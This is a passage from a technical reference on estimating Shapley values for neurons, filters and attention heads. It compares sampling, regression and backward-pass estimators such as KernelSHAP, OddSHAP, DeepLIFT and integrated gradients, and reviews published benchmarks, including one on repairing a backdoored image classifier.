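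Each order requires one new payoff per unit, and each payoff can require many runs. In a single-layer game with 1,000 neurons and 100 background references, 1,000 orders would take 100 million runs of the upper layers. Drawing one random reference for each order reduces this to a million. Because Shapley values are additive, the estimates are still correct on average, although each order gives a noisier estimate. Ghorbani and Zou similarly measure accuracy on a new random batch of 128 images for each order instead of on all 25,000.

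### Finding the top filters with fewer samples

Ghorbani and Zou wanted to identify the 100 filters with the highest signed Shapley values, so they did not need an accurate value for every filter. They added two shortcuts to permutation sampling.

The first is truncation. As the algorithm switches off filters, accuracy eventually falls to about the level of guessing. Once accuracy is below a set threshold, the algorithm stops measuring and records a drop of zero for every remaining filter in that order. Switching off about 10 per cent of Inception-v3's filters at random reaches this point, so truncation skips roughly nine-tenths of the measurements.

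The other shortcut treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must decide which slot machines are worth another try. After each order, the algorithm calculates an interval around every filter's estimated value. It uses the empirical Bernstein inequality, which states that with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$|\phi_i - \hat\phi_i| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(2/\delta)\, \hat\sigma_i^2}{t_i}} \;+\; \frac{7R}{3}\,\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{t_i - 1}.$$

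Here $\hat\phi_i$ is the average of the filter's $t_i$ recorded drops, $\hat\sigma_i^2$ is their variance, and $R$ is the size of the range in which the drops can lie. The algorithm then finds the $k$-th largest estimate, with $k = 100$. It stops sampling a filter once the filter's whole interval lies above or below this estimate, because that settles whether the filter is in the top 100. A small tolerance $\epsilon$ prevents the algorithm from sampling near-ties forever.

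The formula requires many samples even when a filter's drops hardly vary. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $R = 1$, the second term alone takes about 86,000 samples to fall to 0.0001, the tolerance that Ghorbani and Zou chose. They set $R$ to 1 because removing a filter cannot change accuracy by more than 100 percentage points. But accuracy can go up as well as down, so the full range is 2, which would double the number of samples.

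Ghorbani and Zou compared their algorithm with plain permutation sampling on SqueezeNet, a network with 2,976 filters that they had trained to classify faces by gender. Plain sampling took around 100,000 samples per filter. The new algorithm needed 8.7 per cent as many on average, and its values were very close to those from plain sampling, with an $R^2$ of 0.975 and a rank correlation of 0.988. Even filters with few samples had accurate values, so they conclude that the Bernstein intervals are wider than necessary.

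This agreement is good evidence that the bandit shortcut does little harm on that network. It may not be evidence about truncation, since the paper does not specify whether the plain run also used truncation. Both runs also estimate the same game, so their agreement does not show how the ranking would change with another payoff or absence rule.

### What truncation leaves out

Truncation relies on the assumption that adding a unit to a badly damaged network changes nothing. This can fail when one unit is a backup for another. Suppose a network has a main unit $m$, a backup $b$ and a helper $h$, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when switched off, with the payoff

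$$v = 9m + 3b(1 - m) + h.$$

The backup unit adds 3 when the main unit is off and nothing when it is on. The table compares the Shapley values with the average estimates from stopping each order once the payoff is below 5.

| Unit | Shapley value | Truncated value |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Backup | 1.5 | 0 |
| Helper | 1 | 0.5 |

The payoff never exceeds 4 once the main unit is off, so the algorithm stops measuring at that point. It never records the backup's contribution, and it records the helper's only when the helper is turned off before the main unit. The backup therefore drops from second place to last. Sampling more orders would not correct this, because the error is a bias rather than noise.

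For Inception-v3, truncated values mostly describe what a filter adds to a network that still has around 90 per cent of its filters. Stier and colleagues doubt that heavily damaged networks are meaningful, and someone who shares that doubt might prefer truncated values. But these are no longer Shapley values, and they don't sum to the total that Shapley values would. With a full accuracy of 74 per cent and a threshold of 20 per cent, the drops in one order sum to between 54 and 74 percentage points. Ghorbani and Zou give the threshold as 20 per cent in one appendix and 10 per cent in another.

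For SqueezeNet, the truncation threshold was 60 per cent, the accuracy a network gets on the test faces by always choosing the more common gender. If a damaged network switches to always choosing the other gender, its accuracy drops from 60 to 40 per cent. Truncation ignores such drops, which the method would otherwise attribute to whichever filter was removed at that moment.

Truncation also requires a payoff that levels off at a known floor, as accuracy does. It is harder to justify when the payoff is a class score or a generated image, because these can keep changing until the last unit has been turned off.

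### What large networks cost

Ghorbani and Zou's run on the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each, or about 25,000 core-hours. A gradient-based method took 19 hours on the same machines. Ghorbani and Zou report about 45 million forward passes, each on a batch of 128 images, but they also report using 3,000 orders and removing fewer than 1,500 filters in most of them, which gives about 4.5 million passes.

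The 3,000 orders are also hard to reconcile with their stopping rule. The filter in 100th place always has the $k$-th largest estimate inside its interval, so the algorithm should keep sampling it until its margin of error falls to 0.0001. With their stated settings for this network, 3,000 samples leave a margin of at least 0.0023. The run must have stopped early or used different settings. The filters far above the cut-off may still belong in the top 100, but the stated guarantee does not apply to the exact list.

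For Mixtral, *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* used 1,000 random orders of the 256 experts, which amounts to about 256,000 coalitions, without truncation or a bandit. The run took just under nine days on a single A100 graphics processor, roughly three seconds per coalition, even though the researchers had reduced the model's weights to 4 bits each to speed it up.

Whether a thousand orders are enough depends on how much each expert's drops vary. If the drops had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standard error would be about 0.16 points. The model's average accuracy over the nine tasks was 87.8 per cent, so the average credit per expert is at most 0.34 points. With that standard error, an expert worth several points would stand out, but many of the others would be impossible to rank.

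### Fitting a regression to the payoffs

Permutation sampling uses each payoff to estimate the values of at most two units, the one that has just gone off and the one that goes off next. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, uses every payoff to estimate every value. It approximates a coalition's payoff by adding up one number for each unit present, and chooses the numbers that minimise

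$$\sum_{0 < |S| < n} \frac{1}{|S|\,(n - |S|)\,\binom{n}{|S|}} \Bigl(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

while requiring the $\phi_i$ to sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. If the sum covers every coalition, the solution is exactly the Shapley values, a result that the economist Abraham Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988. KernelSHAP solves the same problem for a random sample of coalitions.

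The first example in this reference provides a quick check of the regression. Its two units have payoffs of 4 and 2 alone and 10 together. The two single-unit coalitions have equal weights, so the regression minimises $(4 - \phi_1)^2 + (2 - \phi_2)^2$ subject to $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 10$. At the minimum, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ differ from the single-unit payoffs by the same amount, so $\phi_1 = 6$ and $\phi_2 = 4$, which are the Shapley values.

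KernelSHAP becomes much more accurate if each sampled coalition is paired with its complement, the coalition of all the units it leaves out. Researchers used this method for years without a general explanation of why it worked. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that it improves the estimates. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, then showed that paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same estimates as a larger regression with an extra term for every pair of units. For Inception-v3, pairing avoids the need to fit 148 million of these extra terms.

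Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give a more general explanation. They split the payoff into an odd part, which changes sign when a coalition is swapped for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(\bar S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(\bar S)}{2}.$$

Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. Adding unit $i$ to a coalition $S$ changes the even part by some amount, and adding $i$ to the coalition of all units that are neither $i$ nor in $S$ changes it by the opposite amount. The Shapley formula gives both changes the same weight, so they cancel. Pairing each coalition with its complement separates the two parts, which keeps the even part from affecting the estimates.

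### The strongest recent estimators

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues built on this result to create OddSHAP. It first fits boosted decision trees, a standard prediction method, to the sampled payoffs to find the most important interactions, then runs a regression that includes only odd terms. The researchers compared it with ten other estimators on eight games, allowing each estimator about 100 coalitions per player. The table gives the mean squared errors of four of the estimators on an image classifier and on a model of crime statistics.

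| Estimator | Average rank, 8 games | Error, image game (16 players) | Error, crime game (101 players) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.50 | 0.000013 | 0.13 |
| RegressionMSR | 2.62 | 0.000010 | 0.56 |
| LeverageSHAP | 3.25 | 0.000035 | 0.75 |
| Permutation sampling | 5.62 | 0.00012 | 2.7 |

LeverageSHAP is a version of KernelSHAP that samples all coalition sizes equally often. RegressionMSR calculates the Shapley values of a set of boosted trees and then corrects them for the trees' errors. OddSHAP had the lowest error on all four games with 60 or more players, and its error was at most a ninth of permutation sampling's on every game. Because the squared error of permutation sampling is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled, it would need at least nine times as many orders to match OddSHAP.

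RegressionMSR did slightly better on the image classifier and on a language model. But Boetius and colleagues found its tree-based version erratic in tests on neural networks for tabular data. In the same tests, LeverageSHAP was more accurate than KernelSHAP.

The players in these comparisons were words, image patches, table columns or parts of an artificial game, never hidden units, and no game had more than 101 players. The estimators use only payoffs, so they would run on neurons without modification. At 100 coalitions per player, estimating the values of Mixtral's experts would take 25,600 coalitions, a tenth of what the 1,000 orders required. But Inception-v3 has 170 times as many players as the largest game in the benchmark. If removing a tenth of its filters ruins its accuracy, about nine in ten of the coalitions that LeverageSHAP samples would also have payoffs near chance. A regression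 that adds up one number per filter would fit such a sudden drop badly.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, applied a related method to attention heads. They fitted boosted trees to the payoffs of coalitions of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered multiple-choice questions on American history. They took heads from three layers at a time and used the results to choose which ones to prune. Interactions between heads, especially within a layer, accounted for more of the fitted payoff in the deeper layers, so estimates that ignore interactions may be less reliable there. They judged the method by the pruned model's performance, which does not measure the error in individual Shapley values. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) speeds up this kind of method by calculating the values directly from the trees.

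Studies of neurons still mostly use older methods. For example, *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses Ghorbani and Zou's combination of truncation and bandit sampling to find neurons that matter when a network learns a series of tasks.

### Counting only pairs

Another way to reduce the work is to ignore interactions among three or more units. Any payoff can be split into the amount each unit earns alone and the extra amount, positive or negative, that each group earns beyond its subgroups. A unit's Shapley value is its own amount plus an equal share of the extra from every group it belongs to. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, keeps only the terms for single heads and pairs:

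$$\phi_i \approx \Delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j \ne i} \Delta_{ij}.$$

This is accurate only if the terms for larger groups are small or cancel out, and Bouchaffra's figures suggest otherwise. In the first layer of GPT-2, the pair terms range from about 5.4 to 6.2, and the one triple term he reports is −5.4. Each head belongs to 11 pairs but 55 triples, so triple terms of that size would outweigh the pair terms even though a head's value includes only a third of each triple term.

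The payoff also has problems. It is the entropy of the positions to which the heads attend most, a measure of how varied those positions are, so the values do not concern the model's output. The pair terms have the opposite sign to the one in the paper's general formula, so heads gain credit for duplicating each other when they should lose it. In BERT, another language model, nearly every pair term is 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500. This is the highest entropy that the sample of 500 examples can produce, so the figure probably reflects the sample size more than any redundancy between heads.

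### Bounds that are certain

Sampling gives intervals that probably contain the true Shapley values, whereas VeriSHAP, a method by Boetius and colleagues, gives bounds that are certain to contain them. It divides the coalitions into groups, such as all those that include feature 3 and exclude feature 7. For each group, it calculates, layer by layer through the network, the lowest and highest values the payoff could take. Weighting these limits by each group's share of the Shapley formula gives a lower and an upper bound on every Shapley value. Splitting the groups into smaller ones tightens the bounds until they meet at the exact value.

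In one test, VeriSHAP computed exact values for 64 patches of a handwritten digit in 34 seconds, although there were more than $10^{19}$ coalitions. It could do this because the payoff was constant across many of them. On tabular data, it computed exact values for up to 25 features. It also gave useful bounds for one dataset with 60 features, but not for three others with fewer features.

All these results are for input features. VeriSHAP needs the network's weights and a payoff for which such limits can be calculated, such as one output averaged over background examples. A single-layer game meets both conditions, so VeriSHAP should work for a layer of a few dozen neurons. A whole network with thousands of filters is far larger than anything it has handled.

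### Why the top of the ranking settles first

Halving the gap between two units' values quadruples the number of orders needed to separate them, as it does with background references. Suppose the difference between two filters' drops has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across orders. Separating the filters by two standard errors then takes 16 orders if their values differ by 1 point and 160,000 if they differ by 0.01 points.

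Most of Inception-v3's filters have values close to zero, and a few have much higher ones. The values sum to at most 74 percentage points, so the average filter has a value of about 0.004 points. Neighbours in the middle of the ranking therefore usually differ by far less than 0.01 points, which is too little to separate them with any realistic number of sampled orders. A filter with a value of a whole point stands out almost immediately.

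Neurons near the cut-off for the top group can be as hard to rank as those in the middle. On SqueezeNet, the filters that needed the most samples were those with values close to that of the 100th-ranked filter. An analyst can avoid much of this sampling by putting the cut-off at a wide gap in the estimated values instead of at a round number.

Training affects how wide the gaps between neurons' values are. When Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which switches off random filters during training, the filters' values were more concentrated around zero. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* found that penalising large weights had the opposite effect in small digit classifiers, where a few neurons then made most of the contribution. The number of sampled orders needed to identify the top neurons can therefore differ between networks of the same size.

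## Estimating the values with a backward pass

Permutation sampling runs a network thousands of times with different neurons switched off. A backward pass scores every neuron at once, using about as much computation as a few ordinary runs. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, calculating how strongly each activation affects the output. The scores only approximate Shapley values, and more computing time does not always correct their errors.

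The simplest score of this kind is the gradient multiplied by the difference between the neuron's activation and its reference. The gradient is the change in the output per unit of change in the activation, for a very small change. This score can be far from the Shapley value. In the earlier example $y = \min(1,\, h_1 + h_2) + 0.6\,h_3$, with all three neurons at 1, a small change in $h_1$ or $h_2$ does not affect the output. The scores against a reference of zero are therefore 0, 0 and 0.6, the same as from removing one neuron at a time, whereas the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6.

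### DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the gradient with a multiplier that covers the whole change from the reference to the explained input. If a unit receives a total $z$ and outputs $y$, and the reference gives it $z'$ and $y'$, its multiplier is

$$m = \frac{y - y'}{z - z'}.$$

This is DeepLIFT's rescale rule. For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. To find the multiplier of a neuron several layers back, DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each path from the neuron to the output, then adds the products. The neuron's score is this multiplier times the difference between its activation and its reference activation.

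In the example above, the total $h_1 + h_2$ rises from 0 to 2 while $\min(1,\, h_1 + h_2)$ rises from 0 to 1. The multiplier is therefore 0.5, and DeepLIFT gives the correct values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6.

The backward pass can stop at any hidden layer. Suppose two neurons, $h_1 = 5$ and $h_2 = 1$, feed two neurons in the next layer, $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - 1) = 4$ and $s = h_2 = 1$. The output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(q - s) = 3$. With a reference of $h_1 = h_2 = 0$, $q$, $s$ and the output are also 0.

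1. The total $q - s$ rises by 3 and so does the output, so the output unit's multiplier is 1.
2. Stopping at the second layer gives $q$ a score of 4 and $s$ a score of −1.
3. The total inside $q$ rises by 5, from −1 to 4, while $q$ rises by 4, so its multiplier is 0.8.
4. Continuing to the first layer gives $h_1$ a score of 0.8 × 5 = 4 and $h_2$ a score of −1.

The scores at each layer sum to the output difference of 3, as Shapley values in a single-layer game would, but they differ from the Shapley values, which are 3.5 and −0.5 at both layers.

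DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, repeats this for every reference in the background and averages the scores:

$$\phi_i \approx \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{r \in B} m_i(r)\,(h_i - r_i),$$

where $m_i(r)$ is neuron $i$'s multiplier against the reference $r$. The sum over a layer is then the output minus its average over the background. With 100 references, DeepSHAP needs about 100 backward passes for all the neurons in a network, whereas the earlier estimate for sampling a single layer of 1,000 neurons was 100 million runs.

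### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the explained input. Applied to a layer's activations $h$ with reference $r$, it gives neuron $i$ a score of

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (h_i - r_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}\bigl(r + t(h - r)\bigr)\,dt.$$

Software approximates the integral with an average over a few dozen points, each requiring a backward pass. Expected gradients, a later variant by Erion and colleagues, draws a random reference and a random point on the line for each sample, so it estimates integrated gradients averaged over a background.

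Hong and colleagues define their neuron scores with the exact Shapley formula but estimate them with SHAP's gradient explainer, which uses expected gradients. More samples bring the estimate closer to averaged integrated gradients, which can differ from the Shapley values.

Conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed in 2018, draws the straight line between network inputs instead of hidden activations. As the input $x$ moves away from its reference $x'$, the hidden activations usually follow a curve. The conductance of a hidden neuron $h$ adds up the effect that every input has on the output through that neuron:

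$$\mathrm{Cond}_h = \sum_j (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_j}\,dt.$$

Calculating this directly takes the gradient of every hidden neuron with respect to every input. Shrikumar and colleagues found a faster equivalent in 2018. By the chain rule, the terms $(x_j - x'_j)\,\partial h/\partial x_j$ sum to the rate at which $h$ changes along the line. One can therefore record $h$ at $K$ steps and compute

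$$\mathrm{Cond}_h \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(h^{(k)} - h^{(k-1)}\bigr)\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\Big|_{x^{(k)}}.$$

Computing conductance takes one backward pass per step for all the neurons together. If no connection bypasses the layer, the conductances of its neurons sum to the output difference.

Internal influence, which Leino and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the average gradient of the output with respect to a neuron over a chosen set of inputs, such as the points on the same line. It omits the change in the neuron's activation, so it measures how sensitive the output is to the neuron rather than how much the neuron contributed.

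An example with one input $x$ shows the differences. The hidden neurons are $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, and the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$. When $x$ goes from 0 to 2, so does the output.

| Score | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value in the single-layer game | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients on the layer | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Conductance | 1 | 1 | 2 |
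| Internal influence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Internal influence times activation change | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The output stays at zero until $x$ reaches 1, after which both neurons rise by 1. Conductance therefore gives them equal credit and ignores the earlier rise in $h_1$. The Shapley value gives $h_1$ more, because $h_1$ alone can raise the output to 1 and $h_2$ alone cannot raise it at all.

Some interpretability software uses the formula in the last row and calls it integrated gradients. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) call this formula technically incorrect and conductance the correct version, but report that the two agree closely in practice on language models. Their results support this only on average. The two formulas' mean scores on the benchmark described below were 0.82 and 0.83 over 12 combinations of model and task, but their scores on one task in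 Llama-3.1-8B were 0.39 and 0.62.

Function names can also mislead. *Neuron Attribution*, a page in the documentation for the Captum attribution library, describes a neuron version of integrated gradients that measures how much each network input contributes to one neuron's activation, rather than how much the neuron contributes to the network's output. The library's neuron conductance function does measure the neuron's contribution to the output, but it returns a separate value for each input, and the analyst must add these values to get the neuron's conductance.

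### A small example where both shortcuts fail

For $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 3)$ with activations of (3, 1) and a reference of zero, the output is 1 when both neurons are present and 0 otherwise. Neither neuron changes the output without the other, so their Shapley values are 0.5 each.

The total rises by 4, from −3 to 1, while the output rises by 1. DeepLIFT's rescale rule therefore gives a multiplier of 1/4, and the scores are 0.75 for $h_1$ and 0.25 for $h_2$.

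Integrated gradients follows the line $(3t,\, t)$. The output becomes positive only when $4t$ exceeds 3, so both gradients are 1 for the last quarter of the line and 0 before it. Multiplying the average gradient of 1/4 by the activation differences of 3 and 1 again gives 0.75 and 0.25. The two methods always agree when the layers above the cut are a single nonlinear unit, because both divide the change in the unit's output in proportion to how much each neuron contributes to the change in its total input.

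This error can change which neuron ranks first. If the network also adds the output of a third neuron, which contributes 0.6, that neuron ranks first by Shapley value but second by either shortcut.

The scores of 0.75 and 0.25 are Shapley values for a different game. Suppose we cut $h_1$ into three pieces of size 1 and leave $h_2$ as one piece. The output is positive only if all four pieces are present, so each piece gets 1/4 and the three pieces of $h_1$ get 0.75 together. Integrated gradients extends this idea to infinitely small pieces. A neuron with a larger change in activation therefore counts as more players, even if a neuron with a smaller change is just as necessary for the output.

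DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, which separates the inputs that raise a unit's total from those that lower it and averages each group's effect over the two orders in which the groups can be added. This gives the correct values of 3.5 and −0.5 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - 1 - h_2)$ at (5, 1). But it does not help at (3, 1) in the example above, where both neurons raise the total and the rule still divides the credit in proportion to how much each raises it.

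### When the shortcuts are exact

For a single reference, all these methods give exact Shapley values for a layer's activations if the rest of the network is linear. The values are also exact if the rest of the network contains ReLUs, as long as none of them switches on or off as neurons move between their reference and explained activations.

Integrated gradients on a layer is exact for a wider class of functions, including sums of separate functions of each neuron and sums of products in which no neuron is repeated within a product, such as $h_1 h_2 + h_2 h_3 h_4$. With a reference of zero, each product's credit splits equally among its neurons. Integrated gradients is not exact for $h_1^2 h_2$ with the same reference, because it gives $h_1$ two-thirds of the credit, while the Shapley value gives it half.

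If the method is exact for each reference, the average over the background is also exact. Otherwise, the errors for different references may partly cancel, but they are not guaranteed to.

The shortcuts also keep only some of the Shapley axioms:

| Property | Gradient times difference | DeepLIFT (rescale) | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores sum to the output difference | No | Yes | Yes |
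| A neuron that cannot affect the output gets zero | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Neurons that add the same to every coalition get equal scores | No | No | No |
| Scores for a sum of two outputs are the sums of their scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the (3, 1) example, the two neurons contribute equally to every coalition but get different scores, which violates symmetry. Integrated gradients satisfies only a weaker version of symmetry, which guarantees equal scores for two interchangeable neurons only when they also have equal activations and equal references.

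DeepLIFT can violate the null-player property because its scores depend on how a network computes a function. When $h_2 \ge 0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - 1 - h_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - 1) - h_2)$ are equal. At (5, 1), the rescale rule gives $h_1$ and $h_2$ scores of 3.75 and −0.75 for the first form, and 4 and −1 for the second. A network that subtracted the second form from the first would always output zero, but the rule would give $h_1$ and $h_2$ scores of −0.25 and 0.25.

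### Skip connections

Skip connections let signals bypass the layer at which an analyst cuts a network. Residual networks have many of them, and transformers, the networks behind most language models, have one around every attention and neuron layer.

Suppose a hidden neuron computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and the output is $h + x$, with $x$ carried by a skip connection. When $x$ rises from 0 to 3, the output rises by 6. A backward pass through the full network gives $h$ a score of 3, and the other 3 goes through the skip connection. The score for $h$ is sensible, but the scores in its layer don't sum to the output difference. Cutting the network at $h$ and discarding $x$ would be worse, because the part above the cut would lack one of its inputs.

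Hong and colleagues therefore use a different score for hidden layers in residual and other branching networks. They keep the network whole and multiply the gradient of one class score by the difference between the neuron's activation and its mean over the background:

$$I_i = \frac{\partial T}{\partial h_i}\,\bigl(h_i - \bar h_i\bigr).$$

Here $T$ is the score of the network's top-ranked class. Hong and colleagues do not claim that these hidden-layer scores satisfy the Shapley axioms. The formula is the gradient score from the start of this section with the mean as the reference, so it can also give redundant neurons a score of zero. Conductance would also have left the network intact. It would have credited the redundant neurons in the earlier example, but it needs several gradients instead of one.

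Their search for inputs that flip a classifier's decision provides little evidence about how accurate the neuron scores are. On a two-layer transformer, the search succeeded for 56 of 100 images when it explored branches of the computation in order of appearance, but for only 40 when neuron scores alone set the order. Combining the scores with a preference for short paths raised this to 60, but the preference alone also reached 60, with almost the same median time (238 seconds, against 230 for the combination).

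### Using DeepSHAP to find faulty neurons

In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) use DeepSHAP at hidden layers to decide which neurons to repair. One of the faults they study is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network choose the attacker's preferred class. To create one, they added images with the trigger to the training data, so that these made up 10 per cent of the set, and trained the network further.

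They then give the same triggered image to the original network and the backdoored one, and compute DeepSHAP scores for both, with ordinary images as the background. The absolute difference between a neuron's two scores measures how suspicious it is. They average these differences over each layer to select layers, then pick the most suspicious neurons within them. An optimisation algorithm adjusts those neurons' weights to remove the fault while preserving accuracy.

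The main test of the ranking compares repairs to the top-ranked neurons with repairs to the same number of random or bottom-ranked ones. The table shows the percentage by which each repair reduced the fault.

| Fault | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in an image classifier | 99.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Misclassification of subtly altered images | 95.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Racial bias in an income classifier | 90.8 | 36.4 | 16.7 |

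These large differences show that the ranking finds neurons through which the algorithm can fix the fault. Finding them took 4 to 12 seconds per network in the backdoor experiments. However, the comparison does not show that the Shapley approximation was responsible for the differences, because Sun and colleagues did not run the same repair on neurons ranked by a simpler score, such as the difference in activation between the two networks. They also don't specify whether the random neurons came from the selected layers, so choosing the right layers may account for part of the gap.

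The layer scores may also favour narrow layers, for the same reason that Shapley values in single-layer games do. In VGG16, one of the repaired image networks, the two highest-scoring layers are fully connected layers near the output. In a standard VGG16, each fully connected layer has at most 4,096 neurons, while each of the last convolutional layers has about 100,000 activations.

A neuron can have a high score without carrying the backdoor. Because the score uses the absolute difference, a neuron that the attack suppressed can score as high as one that it activated. One of the channels that Sun and colleagues highlight responded strongly to the object in the original network and much more weakly in the backdoored one.

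Sun and colleagues take the failed repairs of bottom-ranked neurons as a sign that these neurons matter more for normal accuracy than for the fault. Their figures hardly support this, because for the backdoor and the altered images, repairing the bottom-ranked neurons reduced accuracy less than repairing the top-ranked ones.

To find a backdoor, the method also needs a copy of the network from before the attack. A victim who has such a copy could go back to using it.

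### Gradients against learned masks

Arora and colleagues compare backward-pass scores with methods that learn which units to keep. Their method, Matryoshka attribution, learns one score per unit. Each training step keeps roughly the $k$ highest-scoring units, with $k$ chosen at random, and replaces the others with their activations on a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer. It then adjusts the scores to increase the correct answer's lead over the counterfactual answer. Because $k$ varies, the method learns a single ranking for sets of every size.

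The tests also keep the top $k$ units and replace the rest. If $d(k)$ is the correct answer's average lead with $k$ of the $n$ units kept, faithfulness is

$$\mathrm{Faith}(k) = \frac{d(k) - d(0)}{d(n) - d(0)}.$$

The main metric, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of units kept. A ranking that preserved the full network's lead however many units were kept would score about 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.25. Scores can exceed 1 because some units push the output towards the wrong answer. If one unit adds 5 to the lead and another subtracts 2, the full network has a lead of 3, and keeping only the first unit gives a faithfulness of 5/3. A ranking therefore gets a higher CPR if it puts harmful units last.

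Half of the area comes from sets that contain more than half the units, so small sets have little effect on CPR. Arora and colleagues add a second metric, compactness, which measures how often the correct answer stays ahead and gives much more weight to small sets. Its maximum is 1.

The table gives averages over tasks. The results for heads and blocks cover 12 combinations of four language models and several tasks, on validation data. The blocks are MLP blocks, which contain a language model's ordinary neurons, and each block counts as one unit. The results for single MLP neurons cover eight grammar and arithmetic tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, on test data.

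| Method | Heads and blocks: CPR | Heads and blocks: compactness | MLP neurons: CPR | MLP neurons: compactness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | 0.46 | 0.15 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Expected gradients | 1.31 | 0.46 | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Node Pruning (learned mask) | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.85 | 0.19 |
| DBM (learned mask) | 1.48 | 0.31 | 4.76 | 0.25 |
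| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 6.22 | 0.56 |

Matryoshka attribution has by far the highest CPR, but its advantage mostly disappears for small sets. On heads and blocks, its compactness is almost the same as that of integrated gradients. On single neurons, integrated and expected gradients do slightly better. Training Matryoshka attribution more often on small sets brings its compactness on neurons to about 0.62 but lowers its CPR to 3.90.

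The other two learned masks have the opposite weakness, with high CPR and low compactness, partly because each is trained for only one set size. On separate test data, training masks at many sizes narrowed Matryoshka attribution's CPR lead on heads and blocks to 0.21, but took about 50 times as much computation.

The number of steps made a large difference among the backward-pass methods. Integrated gradients had a CPR of 0.82 on heads and blocks with five steps, compared with 1.30 with ten and 1.29 with thirty. Conductance also used five steps, so its score of 0.83 is not evidence that it is worse than integrated gradients. Expected gradients did as well as ten-step integrated gradients with a tenth of the backward passes.

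A single gradient did much better on neurons than on heads and blocks. Replacing a block is a bigger change than replacing one neuron, so a gradient at one point is probably less informative for blocks. The weaker gradient methods also differed from Matryoshka attribution mainly in where they ranked the blocks, and much less in where they ranked the heads.

Arora and colleagues also tested two exact but simpler measurements on heads and blocks. Replacing one unit at a time in the otherwise intact network gave an average CPR of 1.15, below integrated gradients. Restoring one unit at a time in the counterfactual run gave 0.28, about the same as a random ranking. These two measurements are a unit's marginal contributions to the largest and smallest coalitions, so the results give some support for averaging over intermediate states, as both integrated gradients and Shapley values do.

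The comparison does not measure how well any method estimates Shapley values, because Arora and colleagues did not compute them. Even exact Shapley values need not give the best ranking for this test. In the example $y = \min(1,\, h_1 + h_2) + 0.6\,h_3$, the Shapley ranking puts $h_3$ first, but keeping only $h_3$ gives an output of 0.6, while keeping only $h_1$ gives 1. Training a mask should lead to the better choice, since the training objective is close to what CPR measures.

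Matryoshka attribution's scores also have no natural zero. Adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing in the method, so they rank neurons without measuring how much each contributed. Arora and colleagues see this as an advantage, citing a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. The theorem shows that if a method's scores sum to the output difference and add across separate functions, the method can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes. Shapley values have both properties, so an analyst who needs such predictions should test the predictions directly on the network.

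## What happens when the highest-ranked neurons are removed

Researchers usually check a neuron ranking by switching off the highest-ranked neurons and measuring how much worse the network performs. If the ranking is good, performance should drop more than it would after switching off the same number of random neurons, or the top neurons of a rival ranking. In the reverse test, researchers switch off the lowest-ranked neurons, which should reduce performance only a little.

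### Twenty filters out of 17,216

Ghorbani and Zou ranked the filters of Inception-v3 by signed Shapley value, with accuracy as the payoff. They computed the values on 25,000 ImageNet photographs and ran the removal test on another 25,000.

| Filters switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Top 10 | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |
| Top 30 | About chance |
| 20 at random | 74% |

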